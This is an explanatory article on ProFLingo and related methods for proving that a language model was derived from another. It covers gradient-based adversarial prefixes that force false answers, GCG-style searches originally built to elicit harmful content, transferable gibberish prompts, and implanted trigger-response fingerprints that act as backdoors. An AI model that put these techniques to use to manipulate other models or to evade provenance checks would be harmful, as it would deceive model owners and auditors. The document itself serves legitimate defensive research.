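# ProFLingo: detecting copied or derived language models with adversarial queries

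## The problem of proving that one language model was built from another

ProFLingo is a method for testing whether the language model behind a chat service descends from a particular earlier model. It searches for odd-looking queries that make the earlier model give chosen false answers, then counts how many of those answers the tested model also gives. Jin, Zhang and colleagues, a team of five at Virginia Tech, first described it in a May 2024 preprint and published the paper later that year at the IEEE Conference on Communications and Network Security.

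The owner's model is the *original model*, and the service under test runs the *suspect model*. The suspect is a *derived model* if someone made it by changing the original's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model replies). It is an *unrelated model* if its developer never used the original. Most derived models are made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data.

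People fine-tune existing models because training from scratch is expensive. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3,311,616 hours of graphics-processor time, which Jin and colleagues estimate would cost over 13 million dollars on Amazon's cloud, but fine-tuning with a technique such as Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) can be done on consumer hardware. By May 2024, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, held more than 15,000 models related to Llama 2.

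### How a model's origin gets lost

Fine-tuning can turn an English-language model into a Japanese-language one, or a general model into a medical one, and afterwards nobody can tell from the replies which model it was built from. Agreement between two models on ordinary questions doesn't show that one was built from the other either, because any competent model will answer that the sun rises in the east.

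Jin and colleagues consider two situations. In one, a company publishes a model under a licence that restricts commercial use, and somebody fine-tunes it, sells access and claims to have trained it from scratch. In the other, a private model leaks. On January 28, 2024, a user posted a model online that turned out to be Mistral-Medium, which the French company Mistral had supplied only to selected customers. The owner of a leaked model may not have had a chance to put an identifying mark in it before the leak.

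In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that a developer discovered this within hours by intercepting the tool's network traffic and finding the Kimi model's identifier there. Cursor confirmed the base and said it accounted for about a quarter of the total computing, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The developer's method depended on the identifier appearing in the traffic. If a service removes such names, an outsider has little to examine besides the model's replies.

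The same case shows why evidence of provenance is not a legal finding of infringement. Cursor had a commercial licence for Kimi through a partner company, Fireworks, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), so the shared origin was not in itself a breach. Infringement depends on the licence and the law, which a test of the model's behaviour cannot assess. Jin and colleagues call their work "intellectual property protection", but they define this as verifying where a derived model came from, and they treat a high count of matching answers as only a preliminary indication.

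### What the owner can and cannot see

A threat model sets out what each side in a security problem knows and can do. In ProFLingo's threat model, the attacker has the original model, fine-tunes it on any public or private data, and offers the result as an online service. The owner has white-box access to the original model, which means the owner can read its weights and compute with them. The owner has only black-box access to the suspect model, which means sending it a limited number of queries and reading its replies. The owner does not know the suspect model's weights, architecture or prompt template.

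A chat service wraps each user's message in fixed text, called a prompt template, before passing it to the model. The template might open with a line about a curious human talking to a polite AI assistant, followed by labels that show whose turn it is. The model continues the whole text, and the service returns only the continuation. Some platforms let customers set the template themselves, but Jin and colleagues assume the less convenient case, in which the owner can neither see nor change it.

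This attacker fine-tunes the model and keeps quiet about its origin, but is not described as watching for the test or trying to defeat it. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, assume a stronger attacker who knows exactly how the owner's test works, filters the model's output and may have several marked models to compare. Results against the first attacker may not hold against the second.

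### Comparing weights or internal activity

If the owner could read the suspect's weights, the question would often be easy to answer. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats all of a model's weights as one long vector and compares the directions of different models' vectors. On its scale, 100 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Ten descendants of Meta's LLaMA-7B, including one with extensive further training in Chinese, scored between 99.5 and 99.9 against it, while four independently trained models scored between 0.3 and 1.5. One of the four was LLaMA-2, a *same-family model*, meaning one that the original's owner trained separately under similar conditions. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with an added penalty that pushed its vector away from the original direction, the model's test results soon fell to the level of guessing.

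An attacker can evade detection with less computation by rearranging the weights without retraining. In each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, the weight matrices W_Q and W_K affect the output only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix C, replacing W_Q with W_Q C and W_Kᵀ with C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ leaves this product unchanged because C and C⁻¹ cancel. The model's output stays the same, but the direction of its vector changes. Zeng and colleagues therefore compare products of weight matrices that these changes don't affect. On these "invariant terms", the ten descendants scored between 91 and just under 100, and the four other models scored below 3.2.

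Zeng and colleagues propose that each company that keeps its weights private should compute its model's invariant terms internally and publish a picture generated from them. The company would also publish a zero-knowledge proof, which guarantees cryptographically, without revealing the weights, that it did the computation honestly. The pictures are of dogs, and similar dogs are supposed to indicate a shared base model, although Zeng and colleagues concede that the image generator sometimes produces similar dogs for dissimilar models. A larger problem is that the scheme needs the cooperation of whoever runs the suspect model, and a company hiding its base model has good reason to refuse.

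The method of comparing weights also matters. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, measured the distance between the weights of Llama 2 7B and those of other models of its size. Eleven models derived from it lay between 0.7 and 189 units away and three unrelated models between 115 and 145, so no cut-off separates the two groups. Distance grows with the amount of fine-tuning, so a heavily retrained derivative can be farther from the original than an unrelated model is.

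Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, look at a model's internal activity instead of its weights. They feed the same texts to both models and record the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes on the way to a reply. For each model they then tabulate how alike its activations are for every pair of texts, and compare the two tables with a measure called centered kernel alignment:

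CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √( HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y) )

X and Y are the activations of the suspect and the original, and HSIC measures how strongly their two patterns of similarity depend on each other. A value of 1 means that the patterns coincide. Because the method compares pairs of texts, the two models may have layers of different widths, and shuffling or uniformly rescaling the activations does not change the result. With Llama-2-7b as the original and 200 texts, derived models averaged 0.96 and unrelated ones 0.24. Zhang and colleagues report that the method also works on derived models further trained on as many as 700 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), where the invariant terms of HuRef failed. Like HuRef, however, REEF requires activations, which a chat service does not give to outsiders.

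### Implanting a trigger before release

An owner can avoid this obstacle by training a secret into the model before releasing it. Xu and colleagues choose ten keys, strings of random-looking characters drawn from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and the model's own vocabulary, and fine-tune the model to answer each with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". They mix in five ordinary examples for every key so that the model does not start producing nonsense. The training set has at most 60 items, and training takes under a minute for a model with 13 billion weights. The owner releases only the fine-tuned version and can later send a key to any suspect service to check whether it answers with the same word.

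A false claimant could find some strange question and answer in another company's model and declare the pair a secret mark. Chain & Hash, a scheme by Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft, addresses this by not letting the owner choose which answer goes with each question. The owner writes a set of questions, ten in their protocol, and fixes a list of 256 possible answers. For each question, the owner applies a cryptographic hash function, which turns text into a number that nobody can predict or steer, to that question together with all the questions and possible answers. The last byte of the result determines the answer. Changing a single question reshuffles all the answers, and the chance of guessing k of them correctly is at most (1/256)ᵏ. The owner then fine-tunes the model on the question-answer pairs, varying the surrounding instructions and adding random text so that the trained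 answers survive a change of template.

Two correct answers out of ten are enough to establish ownership. Based on measurements of unmarked models, Russinovich and colleagues estimate a one in 1,000 chance of an accidental match on a single question, which implies a false alarm in about 4.5 out of 100,000 cases. If two parties find their marks in the same model, ownership goes to the one who can show a mark in the earliest public version.

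Both schemes work over a chat service, but the owner must alter the model before anyone else gets hold of it, so neither helps with a model that has already been released or leaked unmarked. Jin and colleagues add that an owner who reveals a trigger to prove a claim also shows the attacker what to train away. They cite work suggesting that a marked model may produce its trigger words more often than other words, which could expose them. The alteration can also make the model worse. Xu and colleagues found that retraining all the weights on the keys, the variant they recommend for black-box use, lowered scores on standard tests unless they took further precautions. To avoid the same drop, Russinovich and colleagues also train on ordinary questions and penalize departures from the original model's answers.

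### Two uses of the word "fingerprint"

Xu and colleagues call the secret they implant in a model a fingerprint, while Jin and colleagues call it a watermark, because the two groups define the terms differently. For Xu and colleagues, a watermark marks a model's output, which helps determine whether a machine wrote a given text or whether somebody trained a model on the output of a paid service. A fingerprint identifies the model itself, whether the owner added it or found it there. Russinovich and colleagues make the same distinction. Jin and colleagues follow the older literature on image models, in which the owner adds a watermark to a model but finds a fingerprint already in it.

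In their survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) document the confusion and agree with Jin and colleagues, listing Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash under watermarks and ProFLingo under fingerprints. The distinction has some basis, since someone checking a watermark looks for a known secret, while someone checking a fingerprint judges how similar two models are. Liu and colleagues note that conclusions about similarity are generally probabilistic. The secret trigger and response can be called an "implanted fingerprint", so that "fingerprint" alone means a property that a model already has and that identifies it and its descendants.

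### Finding behaviour the model already has

ProFLingo relies on a fingerprint in this narrower sense. The owner uses the original model's weights to find queries that cause it to make particular mistakes, then sends those queries to the suspect model. Because this doesn't require changing the original model, the owner can use the method even after a release or leak, and can generate new queries once the old ones are public.

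The idea comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by optimisation so that a model gives a wrong or chosen output. Researchers first studied them as an attack on image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures. Adding carefully computed noise, often too faint to notice, makes the classifier give the wrong label. In *IPGuard*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) used this weakness to identify copied classifiers. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, and the exact boundaries between regions are specific to that classifier. Cao and colleagues search for images close to a boundary, record the labels that the owner's classifier gives them, and check whether a suspect classifier gives the same labels.

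The inputs should lie close to the boundary but not on it. A slight change to the weights flips the label of an input on the boundary, so the owner would miss a fine-tuned copy. Independently trained classifiers tend to agree on inputs far from the boundary, so the owner would mistake unrelated models for copies. In tests on three image collections, the method recognised copies that the experimenters had fine-tuned, retrained or compressed, and cleared dozens of unrelated classifiers. Even so, Cao and colleagues describe a match only as a sign of potential piracy, after which the owner might gather other evidence and sue.

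An attacker may also have trained a substitute on the answers that the owner's service gives, without ever having the weights. For this case, Lukas and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, looked for "conferrable" adversarial examples, which transfer from a classifier to models derived from it but not to independently trained ones. An owner needs this restriction because an example that fools every model, though more useful to an ordinary attacker, would also implicate independently trained models.

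Jin and colleagues pursue the same goal for language models, where it is harder to reach for two reasons. First, a chat service places each query inside a template that the original model's owner cannot see, whereas an image classifier receives the image unchanged. Second, the words in a query may suggest an answer that an unrelated model would also give, a problem that meaningless noise in an image does not create.

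## How ProFLingo builds its queries

Each ProFLingo query pairs an easy question with a false answer, the target, that the owner wants the original model to give. For the question "Where does the sun rise?", Jin and colleagues chose the target "The sun rises in the north." The query itself consists of three pieces of text joined end to end:

a = r ∥ s ∥ q

Here q is the question, and s is the fixed phrase "simply answer:", which encourages a short reply that is easy to judge. The search changes only the prefix r. For Llama-2-7b, it produced a prefix that begins "igoavenquestcionesTasksIND" and goes on in the same way for 32 tokens.

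The service places this query inside its prompt template, typically between a label for the human and a label for the assistant, and the model continues from there. An unmodified model would write that the sun rises in the east, as would the original model without the prefix, but the prefix makes the original model write "north".

### Why ordinary adversarial text makes a poor fingerprint

Existing methods could already find text that makes a language model produce a chosen output, but that text may work only inside the template used during the search. An owner who tests a derived model behind a different template would then see correct answers and fail to detect that the model was derived from theirs.

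A prefix may also suggest the false answer to any model, as in Jin and colleagues' example, which repeats "The sun rises in the north!" three times. Most models still answer correctly, but a model that doesn't may simply have followed the hint.

Making the prefix unreadable does not remove this problem, because text that is gibberish to people can still work as an instruction to many unrelated models. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for garbled prompts that have the same effect on a model as ordinary ones. For example, they found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" as a replacement for "Name two ways to aerate soil". They optimised 100 such prompts on Vicuna, a derivative of Llama 2, and sent them to 14 models. On 13 of these, more than half of the replies earned the top mark for answering the original request, including 75 out of 100 on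 Google's Gemini Pro and 62 on GPT-4. These prompts started from readable suggestions and were meant to preserve a meaning, so they probably transfer more easily than a prefix that starts from random fragments and aims at a false answer.

### The objective

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated after the template, the query and the earlier tokens of the target. Jin and colleagues write h[a] for the query a inside the template h. They look for the prefix that minimises this loss:

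L = − Σ log P(t | h[a]), summed over all templates h in a set H

P(t | h[a]) is the probability that the original model continues h[a] with the target t. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so the minus sign makes the loss positive. The loss gets smaller as the target becomes more probable.

Because the loss adds up the negative logarithms of the target's probability in each template, failing in one template raises a prefix's loss sharply. Suppose one prefix gives the target a probability of 0.7 in the first template and 0.1 in the second. Its loss is 0.36 + 2.30, or about 2.66. Another prefix gives 0.35 in both, for a loss of 1.05 + 1.05, or about 2.10. The search ranks the second prefix higher because it works moderately well in both templates, even though the first has the higher average probability.

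Jin and colleagues used two templates. One, adapted from the Alpaca project, introduces the user's message as an instruction describing a task. The other, from FastChat, introduces a conversation with an assistant. They hoped that a prefix that works in both would also work in the suspect model's template.

A model can produce the target even when the target's total probability is low. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* that a model that always picks the most probable next token will produce any output whose total probability is at least 0.5, and often produces outputs with much lower totals. For example, eight tokens with a probability of 0.7 each have a joint probability of only about 0.06, even though each is the model's first choice. The sunrise query first worked in both templates at a loss of 5.56,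 which corresponds to a probability of about 0.06 in each.

### Three constraints on the prefix

The search uses only tokens that represent parts of words, such as suffixes, to keep the prefix from forming sentences or hints. Some of these fragments are also words, so the prefix can still contain recognisable words, such as "True" and "Where" in the sunrise prefix. Restricting the vocabulary need not make the search much less effective. When Melamed and colleagues removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary from their own search, they found no statistically significant change in how well the resulting prompts worked.

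The second constraint keeps the target's keyword, here "north", out of the prefix. The filter checks the decoded text, so it also catches a keyword assembled from two fragments. But it removes the target's meaning only in part, because it does not catch translations or related words. The sunrise prefix contains "norte", which is Spanish for "north". In another published example, the question is "What season follows summer?", the target is winter, and the prefix contains "iced", "snow" and "Dec". These hints did not mislead the eight unrelated models in the demonstration, which all still answered autumn or fall.

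Jones and colleagues used a broader filter for a similar purpose. When they searched for prompts that produce a given output, they barred the output's own tokens and any token that begins with all but the last letter of one of them. For the output "north", this rule would exclude "norte", because it begins with "nort". The rule would still allow "snow" in a query about winter.

The third constraint concerns tokenization. The search works on token sequences, but the owner can send a service only text. The service's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, must then encode that text again. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that a standard tokenizer always encodes a given text the same way, although many different token sequences decode to that text. *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (2024) gives an example from GPT-2, whose tokenizer turns "aaaa" into a single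 token. Two "aa" tokens also decode to "aaaa", but encoding that text again yields the single token.

A prefix that contained such a pair would work during the search and then reach the service as a different sequence. Jin and colleagues therefore accept a prefix x only if

x = encode(decode(x))

ProFLingo also checks the complete query, since the end of the prefix could merge with the words that follow. Small changes like this can matter a lot. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word, their garbled prompts generally lost more of their effect than ordinary prompts did.

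### Searching for the prefix

With 32 positions and 32,000 tokens to choose from, there would be about 10¹⁴⁴ possible prefixes. The restriction to word fragments still leaves too many for a computer to try one by one, so ProFLingo starts with 32 random fragments and improves them over 256 rounds, or epochs.

At the start of each epoch, the owner computes which changes are likely to reduce the loss. Tokens are discrete, so calculus can't be applied directly to the choice between them. The usual solution is to represent each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the chosen token's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on optimising prompts, explains that multiplying this vector by the model's embedding matrix gives the same result as looking the token up in a table. Unlike a lookup, the multiplication has a gradient. For each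 position in the prefix, the gradient estimates how the loss would change if any token's entry were increased slightly.

A real replacement isn't a small adjustment, however. It changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, and the estimate may be wrong over such a distance. ProFLingo therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. Jin and colleagues use the letter k both for the target's keyword and for the length of this shortlist; here m stands for the length. An epoch then proceeds as follows:

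1. For each position, take the m = 128 tokens that the gradient ranks as most promising, and draw b = 16 of them at random.
2. Make a candidate prefix from each draw by replacing one token of the current prefix. With 32 positions, this gives up to 512 candidates.
3. Discard candidates that contain the keyword or do not encode back to the same tokens.
4. Run the original model on the remaining candidates and compute their exact losses.
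5. Apply the best replacement, set aside all other candidates for that position, and add the next-best replacement from another position. Continue until an addition makes the loss rise, then undo that addition and end the epoch.

The last step rechecks the loss after every addition, because the candidates' losses were measured separately and replacements can interfere with each other. Suppose the current loss is 5.0. A new token at position 4 reduces it to 4.2, and a new token at position 19 would by itself reduce it to 4.4. Together they reduce it to 3.9, so both stay. A third replacement would also reduce the loss by itself, but added to the other two it raises the loss to 4.1. The search drops it and starts the next epoch from 3.9, with new gradients.

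The search runs for all 256 epochs, and the owner keeps the query with the lowest loss. Continuing after an early success makes the target more probable but takes up most of the computing time. Some targets are harder to reach than others. The sunrise query first succeeded in one template in epoch 6 and in both in epoch 8. The query for "What do bees make?", with the target "Bees make tomato sauce", first succeeded in one template in epoch 13 and in both in epoch 30. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how unconventional the target is and advise choosing targets with care.

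Building one query takes about 1.5 hours on a single Nvidia A10G graphics processor, so the paper's set of 50 takes about 75 hours. The model's owner only has to build a set once, and sending the finished queries to a suspect model takes very little time.

### How the search differs from GCG and ARCA

ProFLingo's search builds on earlier methods. The closest is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find text that makes chat models produce harmful content. GCG also uses one-hot gradients to choose possible replacements and then computes their exact losses, but it keeps only the best replacement in each step. ProFLingo can keep several, so it can make more replacements from each batch of calculations.

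ARCA, a method by Jones and colleagues, goes through the positions in turn and updates one token at a time. It ranks the possible replacements at each position by averaging gradients taken at several randomly chosen tokens, instead of using the gradient at the current token. It then computes the exact scores of the highest-ranked tokens and keeps the best. Jones and colleagues designed ARCA to find failures before a model is released, and it can adjust the output as well as the prompt. They found that prompts that caused failures in GPT-2 often caused similar ones in GPT-3. This transfer is useful to an auditor but would be a defect in a fingerprint, which should work only on the original model and models derived from it.

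ProFLingo also targets whole sentences, whereas Jones and colleagues timed ARCA on outputs of up to three tokens. Later work keeps ProFLingo's basic approach but changes the search objective. *SRAF* (2025), for instance, extends the search to several related models at once.

### Scoring the replies

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it every query, judges each reply and calculates the target response rate (TRR), the share of queries to which the model gives the target. A reply counts as a match if the first thing it states is the target or something equivalent. For example, "North." counts, but "The sun rises over the Atlantic Ocean to the north" does not, because it contains the keyword without meaning the same as the target. In the example about the seasons, one derived model answered "Invierno", Spanish for "winter", which a person can recognise as a match. Jin and colleagues turned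 off random word choice in the models they ran themselves, so that anyone repeating the test would get the same replies.

Having people judge the replies is impractical when there are many models to score. For a long series of fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7b, Jin and colleagues instead checked whether the keyword appeared in the first sentence of the reply. They acknowledge that this can overestimate or underestimate the TRR, and the sentence about the Atlantic would have passed. Orca-2-7b and Mistral-7B-OpenOrca had been trained to reason step by step before answering, so the team ended each query to them with a request to give only the simple answer.

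If C(M, a, t) is 1 when model M gives the target t in response to query a, and 0 when it does not, the TRR of M over a set D of N queries is

TRR(M) = (1/N) Σ C(M, a, t), summed over all queries in D

With 50 queries, each match adds 0.02 to the TRR. Some later papers, including *EverTracer* (2025), call this kind of measure the fingerprint success rate. A suspect model's TRR means little by itself and has to be compared with the TRRs of models known to be unrelated to the original.

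If the owner discloses the queries in a dispute, the operator of the suspect model can train it to answer them correctly, just as an attacker can train away a disclosed trigger. Jin and colleagues argue that the owner can generate a practically unlimited supply of new queries by running the search again from new random fragments. At the speed they report, generating 50 replacements would take 75 hours on one processor. The replacements would be useful only if training on the old queries had not also made the model resistant to new ones.

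## What the target response rate shows about a model's origin

Jin and colleagues tested ProFLingo on two original models, Meta's Llama-2-7b and Mistral's Mistral-7B-v0.1. They built 50 queries for each and sent them to eight derived models and eight unrelated ones. The derived models were popular downloads from Hugging Face, including Japanese, Chinese and Spanish versions of Llama 2 and a medical model called Meditron. Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi-2 and two commercial services, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, were among the unrelated models. Each original also served as an unrelated model for the other.

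The models derived from Llama-2-7b had target response rates between 0.18 and 0.58, and those derived from Mistral-7B-v0.1 had rates between 0.14 and 0.32. Fine-tuning thus removes much of the fingerprint, and most derived models give the target response to fewer than half of the queries. But no unrelated model had a rate above 0.04 in either test.

The number of fine-tuning examples is a poor predictor of how much of the fingerprint remains. In the preprint, Meditron kept a target response rate of 0.46 after fine-tuning on 21.1 million examples, while Microsoft's Orca-2-7b fell to 0.36 after 817,000. A Japanese model fine-tuned in two stages still scored 0.42.

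The lowest scores came from the owners' own chat models, Llama-2-7b-chat at 0.18 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 at 0.14. The preprint suggests this is because Meta and Mistral have the resources to fine-tune much more heavily than anyone else, including training on human preferences and for safety. This is plausible for Meta. But Mistral AI's model card, *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0-2*, presents Mistral 7B Instruct as a quick demonstration of how easily the base model can be fine-tuned. That doesn't sound like an exceptional effort, so the kind of fine-tuning may matter as much as the amount.

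Jin and colleagues also compared their queries with ones made by GCG and ARCA, two earlier search methods. Phi-2, an unrelated model, gave the target response to GCG's queries at a rate of 0.16. This is higher than the rate for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a derived model, with ProFLingo's queries. An owner using GCG's queries therefore could not tell a weak match from a false alarm. The comparison supports ProFLingo's restrictions on the prefix, though the GCG and ProFLingo searches also differ in other ways.

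### Choosing a threshold

Any threshold between 0.04 and 0.14 would sort all the derived and unrelated models correctly, but a threshold chosen after seeing the scores may do worse on new models. In the published paper, Jin and colleagues set no threshold and consider only whether the suspect's TRR is significantly higher than that of unrelated models. In the preprint they used 0.1, which they called arbitrary and without theoretical support. They considered a TRR of about 0.2 reasonable grounds for a positive finding when the highest unrelated score is 0.04, and found scores around 0.1 hard to judge.

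The preprint also suggests using the owner's chat model as the reference, on the assumption that nobody else will fine-tune as heavily. For Llama-2-7b, the cut-off would then be 0.18. This makes the test depend on a single model, and an owner who has never released a chat version has no such reference.

A significance test gives a better idea of how strong the weakest matches are. Given the total number of matches in two groups, Fisher's exact test calculates the probability, called the p-value, that chance alone would give the suspect model at least as many matches as it got. A small p-value is evidence against chance. The table shows the results of the one-sided test for the two weakest derived models and for Llama-2-13b, a same-family model.

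| Suspect model | Matches | p-value against the highest unrelated model (2 of 50) | p-value against all eight unrelated models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 9 of 50 | 0.026 | 0.00005 (10 of 400) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 7 of 50 | 0.08 | 0.0003 (7 of 400) |
| Llama-2-13b | 5 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.018 (10 of 400) |

Llama-2-7b-chat scores significantly higher than the highest-scoring unrelated model at the conventional 0.05 level, but Mistral-7B-Instruct does not. This comparison is strict because it uses the unrelated model that happened to match most often. Pooling all eight unrelated models makes both results look overwhelming, but it also makes Llama-2-13b significant, even though that model is not a fine-tune of Llama-2-7b.

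The pooled figures overstate the evidence because all eight models received the same 50 queries, so the 400 replies are not independent trials. The ten matches for Llama-2 might come from ten queries that each misled one model, or from two queries that each misled five. In the second case, the other 48 queries misled no unrelated model, and the owner should discount the suspect's answers to those two.

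Shared queries can also strengthen the evidence when the comparison is with a single model. A paired test, such as McNemar's, ignores queries on which both models gave the target or neither did. Suppose the two queries that misled the unrelated model also misled Llama-2-7b-chat. Then seven queries misled only Llama-2-7b-chat, and the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 128, or 0.008. If the two models matched on entirely different queries, the split is nine to two and the p-value is 0.033. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same two cases give 0.031 and 0.09. The same pair of TRRs can therefore be significant or not, depending on which queries produced the matches, so an owner making a claim should publish the result of every query.

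The owner wants to know how often an unrelated model would score as high as the suspect, but only eight unrelated models represent all the others, and more queries can't fix that. If the suspect were another unrelated model like these eight, it would have a one in nine chance of scoring highest. A test based only on rank therefore can't give a p-value below about 0.11, even if the suspect's TRR is perfect, and reaching 0.01 would take 99 unrelated models. Ranks ignore the size of the gap, and a score of 0.58 against 0.04 is obviously more convincing than 0.14 against 0.04. But turning that gap into a false-alarm rate requires an assumption about how the scores of unrelated models vary, and eight models are too few to check it.

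Later work treats false alarms more strictly. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reports how many related models a test detects when it may wrongly flag only 1% of unrelated pairs, measured on 672 such pairs. Some of those pairs are harder to tell from related ones because they have similar architectures and training recipes. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) goes further by deriving exact p-values, under stated assumptions, for testing whether a suspect model is independent of the owner's training record, while ProFLingo has no comparable guarantee.

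The choice of unrelated models matters as well as their number. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends controls from the same field as the model in question, so a French-language model for writing Python code would ideally be compared with other French Python models. By the same reasoning, an owner who suspects that a Japanese medical service is built on their model should measure how often unrelated Japanese or medical models give the target responses, because general English-language assistants may give them at a different rate.

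An owner could also test each new query on a few unrelated models and drop any that trigger the target response. Stemma filters its own questions in a similar way. The models used for screening would then score close to zero by construction, so the owner would need different unrelated models to estimate the false-alarm rate.

### Human judgement and repeated attempts

People scored the replies in the main experiments, and scorers may disagree on borderline ones. Two disputed replies out of 50 change the TRR by 0.04, which equals the highest score of any unrelated model. The count would be more credible in a dispute if the scorers didn't know which model wrote each reply.

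When a service chooses its words partly at random, Jin and colleagues count a query as successful if the target appears in at least one of three sampled attempts. This helps detect a derived model whose replies vary, but it also gives an unrelated model three chances to produce the target. A model that produces a target 4% of the time on a single attempt will produce it at least once in three independent attempts about 11.5% of the time. An owner who allows a suspect service three attempts should therefore allow unrelated models three as well, because comparing the service with models that answered once, with random choice turned off, would inflate the difference in response rates.

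### Similar models that nobody fine-tuned from the original

Mistral-7B-v0.2 gave the target answer to 35 of the 50 queries built on Mistral-7B-v0.1. Its target response rate (TRR) of 0.70 is more than twice that of any model in the derived group, yet Jin and colleagues class it as a same-family model. They attribute the score to similarities in architecture, data or training. On this view, the false answers that ProFLingo finds depend on a model's decision boundaries, and models trained in similar ways have similar boundaries.

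It is also possible that v0.2 does descend from v0.1. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) calls v0.2 "an update to our first open model". According to the model card, v0.2 accepts 32,000 tokens of text, up from 8,000 in v0.1, encodes word positions with a different setting, and removes a limit on how much of the preceding text each layer can use directly. A developer could make these changes by training the existing model further, although Mistral does not say on either page that it did so. In a Hugging Face discussion, *Was this model based of Mistral-7B-v0.2 from the start?*, users noticed that Mistral had previously named v0.1 as the base on the card for the v0.2 chat model. One of them guessed that Mistral had copied the old text and forgotten to correct it.

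If v0.2 inherited v0.1's weights, the 0.70 is a correct detection and the label is wrong. The high score would then not be surprising, because v0.2 had no chat training to disturb the fingerprint and the preprint's test used a prompt template very close to one used in the search. Both models' weights are public, so comparing them directly could show whether v0.2 inherited v0.1's.

Llama-2-13b is a clearer case. It has nearly twice as many weights as Llama-2-7b, so it can't be an ordinary fine-tuned copy, but it still scored 0.10. That is exactly the preprint's threshold and more than twice the highest score for an unrelated model.

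Jin and colleagues reply that such cases do no harm in practice, because only the original's owner has the means to train so similar a model, and owners don't need protection against their own models. This argument has some force when a company keeps its training data and methods secret, but less when a developer publishes them, because an outsider with enough computing power could then repeat the training.

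The reply also covers only who trained the similar model, not who later built on it. Suppose a company sells access to one model and gives away a sibling under a permissive licence. If a customer lawfully fine-tunes the free model, the result may give the target responses to queries built on the private one. The high TRR would correctly identify the model family, but it would be false to accuse the customer of copying the private model.

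The same problem arises when the owner's model is derived from another model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared weights and confirmed that Miqu-70B, which leaked from Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B. If Mistral had built queries on Miqu-70B, another company's model made directly from Llama 2-70B might have given the target responses to some of them without containing any of Mistral's work. To rule this out, Mistral would have had to test its queries on Llama 2-70B and its other descendants, and keep only those that worked on Miqu-70B alone.

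CodeLlama-7b shows how much the labels affect the results. Meta made this programming model by training Llama 2 on more than 500 billion further tokens. The preprint lists it as derived, with a TRR of 0.12, but the published paper moves it to the same-family group. The preprint's label fits the usual meaning of "derived" better, because CodeLlama started from Llama 2's weights. The change also removes the preprint's lowest-scoring derived model from the derived group, which makes the gap between derived and unrelated models look wider.

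The preprint defends the method by pointing out that GPT-3's entire training used about 300 billion tokens, so a company able to fine-tune on 500 billion could have trained its own model. That explains why such cases might be rare, but the match is still weak when they occur. Traces of descent can survive training on this scale even when few appear in the replies. Zhu and colleagues identified Llemma as a descendant of Llama 2 after it had been trained on 750 billion more tokens, though they needed access to its weights.

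Two controlled experiments support the suspicion that many fingerprints measure similarity more than descent. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compares true descendants of a model with decoys, which started from different random weights but learned from the same kinds of text. Existing methods largely measured how similar the models' training texts were, and training a descendant on very different text, such as computer code, could hide its origin. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested IPGuard, an image-classifier method that ProFLingo partly builds on, against independently trained models with the same architecture and models trained to imitate the original. IPGuard sometimes ranked such models above true descendants. Neither paper measured ProFLingo directly, but both findings fit its high score for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and its low score for CodeLlama.

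### Models trained on the original's output

In distillation, a developer trains a new model to reproduce the output of an existing one. The preprint, but not the published paper, reports a test of one distilled model, MiniMA-3B, a smaller model made from Llama-2-7b. It gave the target response to 12 of the 50 queries, a TRR of 0.24. Jin and colleagues took this as a sign that ProFLingo might help against people who copy a model through its answers, but said that confirming this would need more research. They had neither the computing power to distil models themselves nor enough existing distilled models to test.

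MiniMA-3B's score of 0.24 is higher than Llama-2-7b-chat's, so it would be taken for a fine-tuned copy. Whether this is a success depends on what the owner wants to prove. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights. An owner whose terms of service forbid training on the model's answers would still want to detect such a model, but would need to accuse its developer of breaking those terms, not of copying the model.

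One example also can't show how the student acquired the fingerprint. Developers sometimes start a small model from selected weights of a larger one. Zhu and colleagues, for example, traced the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to Llama 3.1-8B. A student made this way could inherit the false answers through its weights as well as by imitating its teacher. A better test would distil several students from random starting weights and compare them with models trained on the same data without a teacher.

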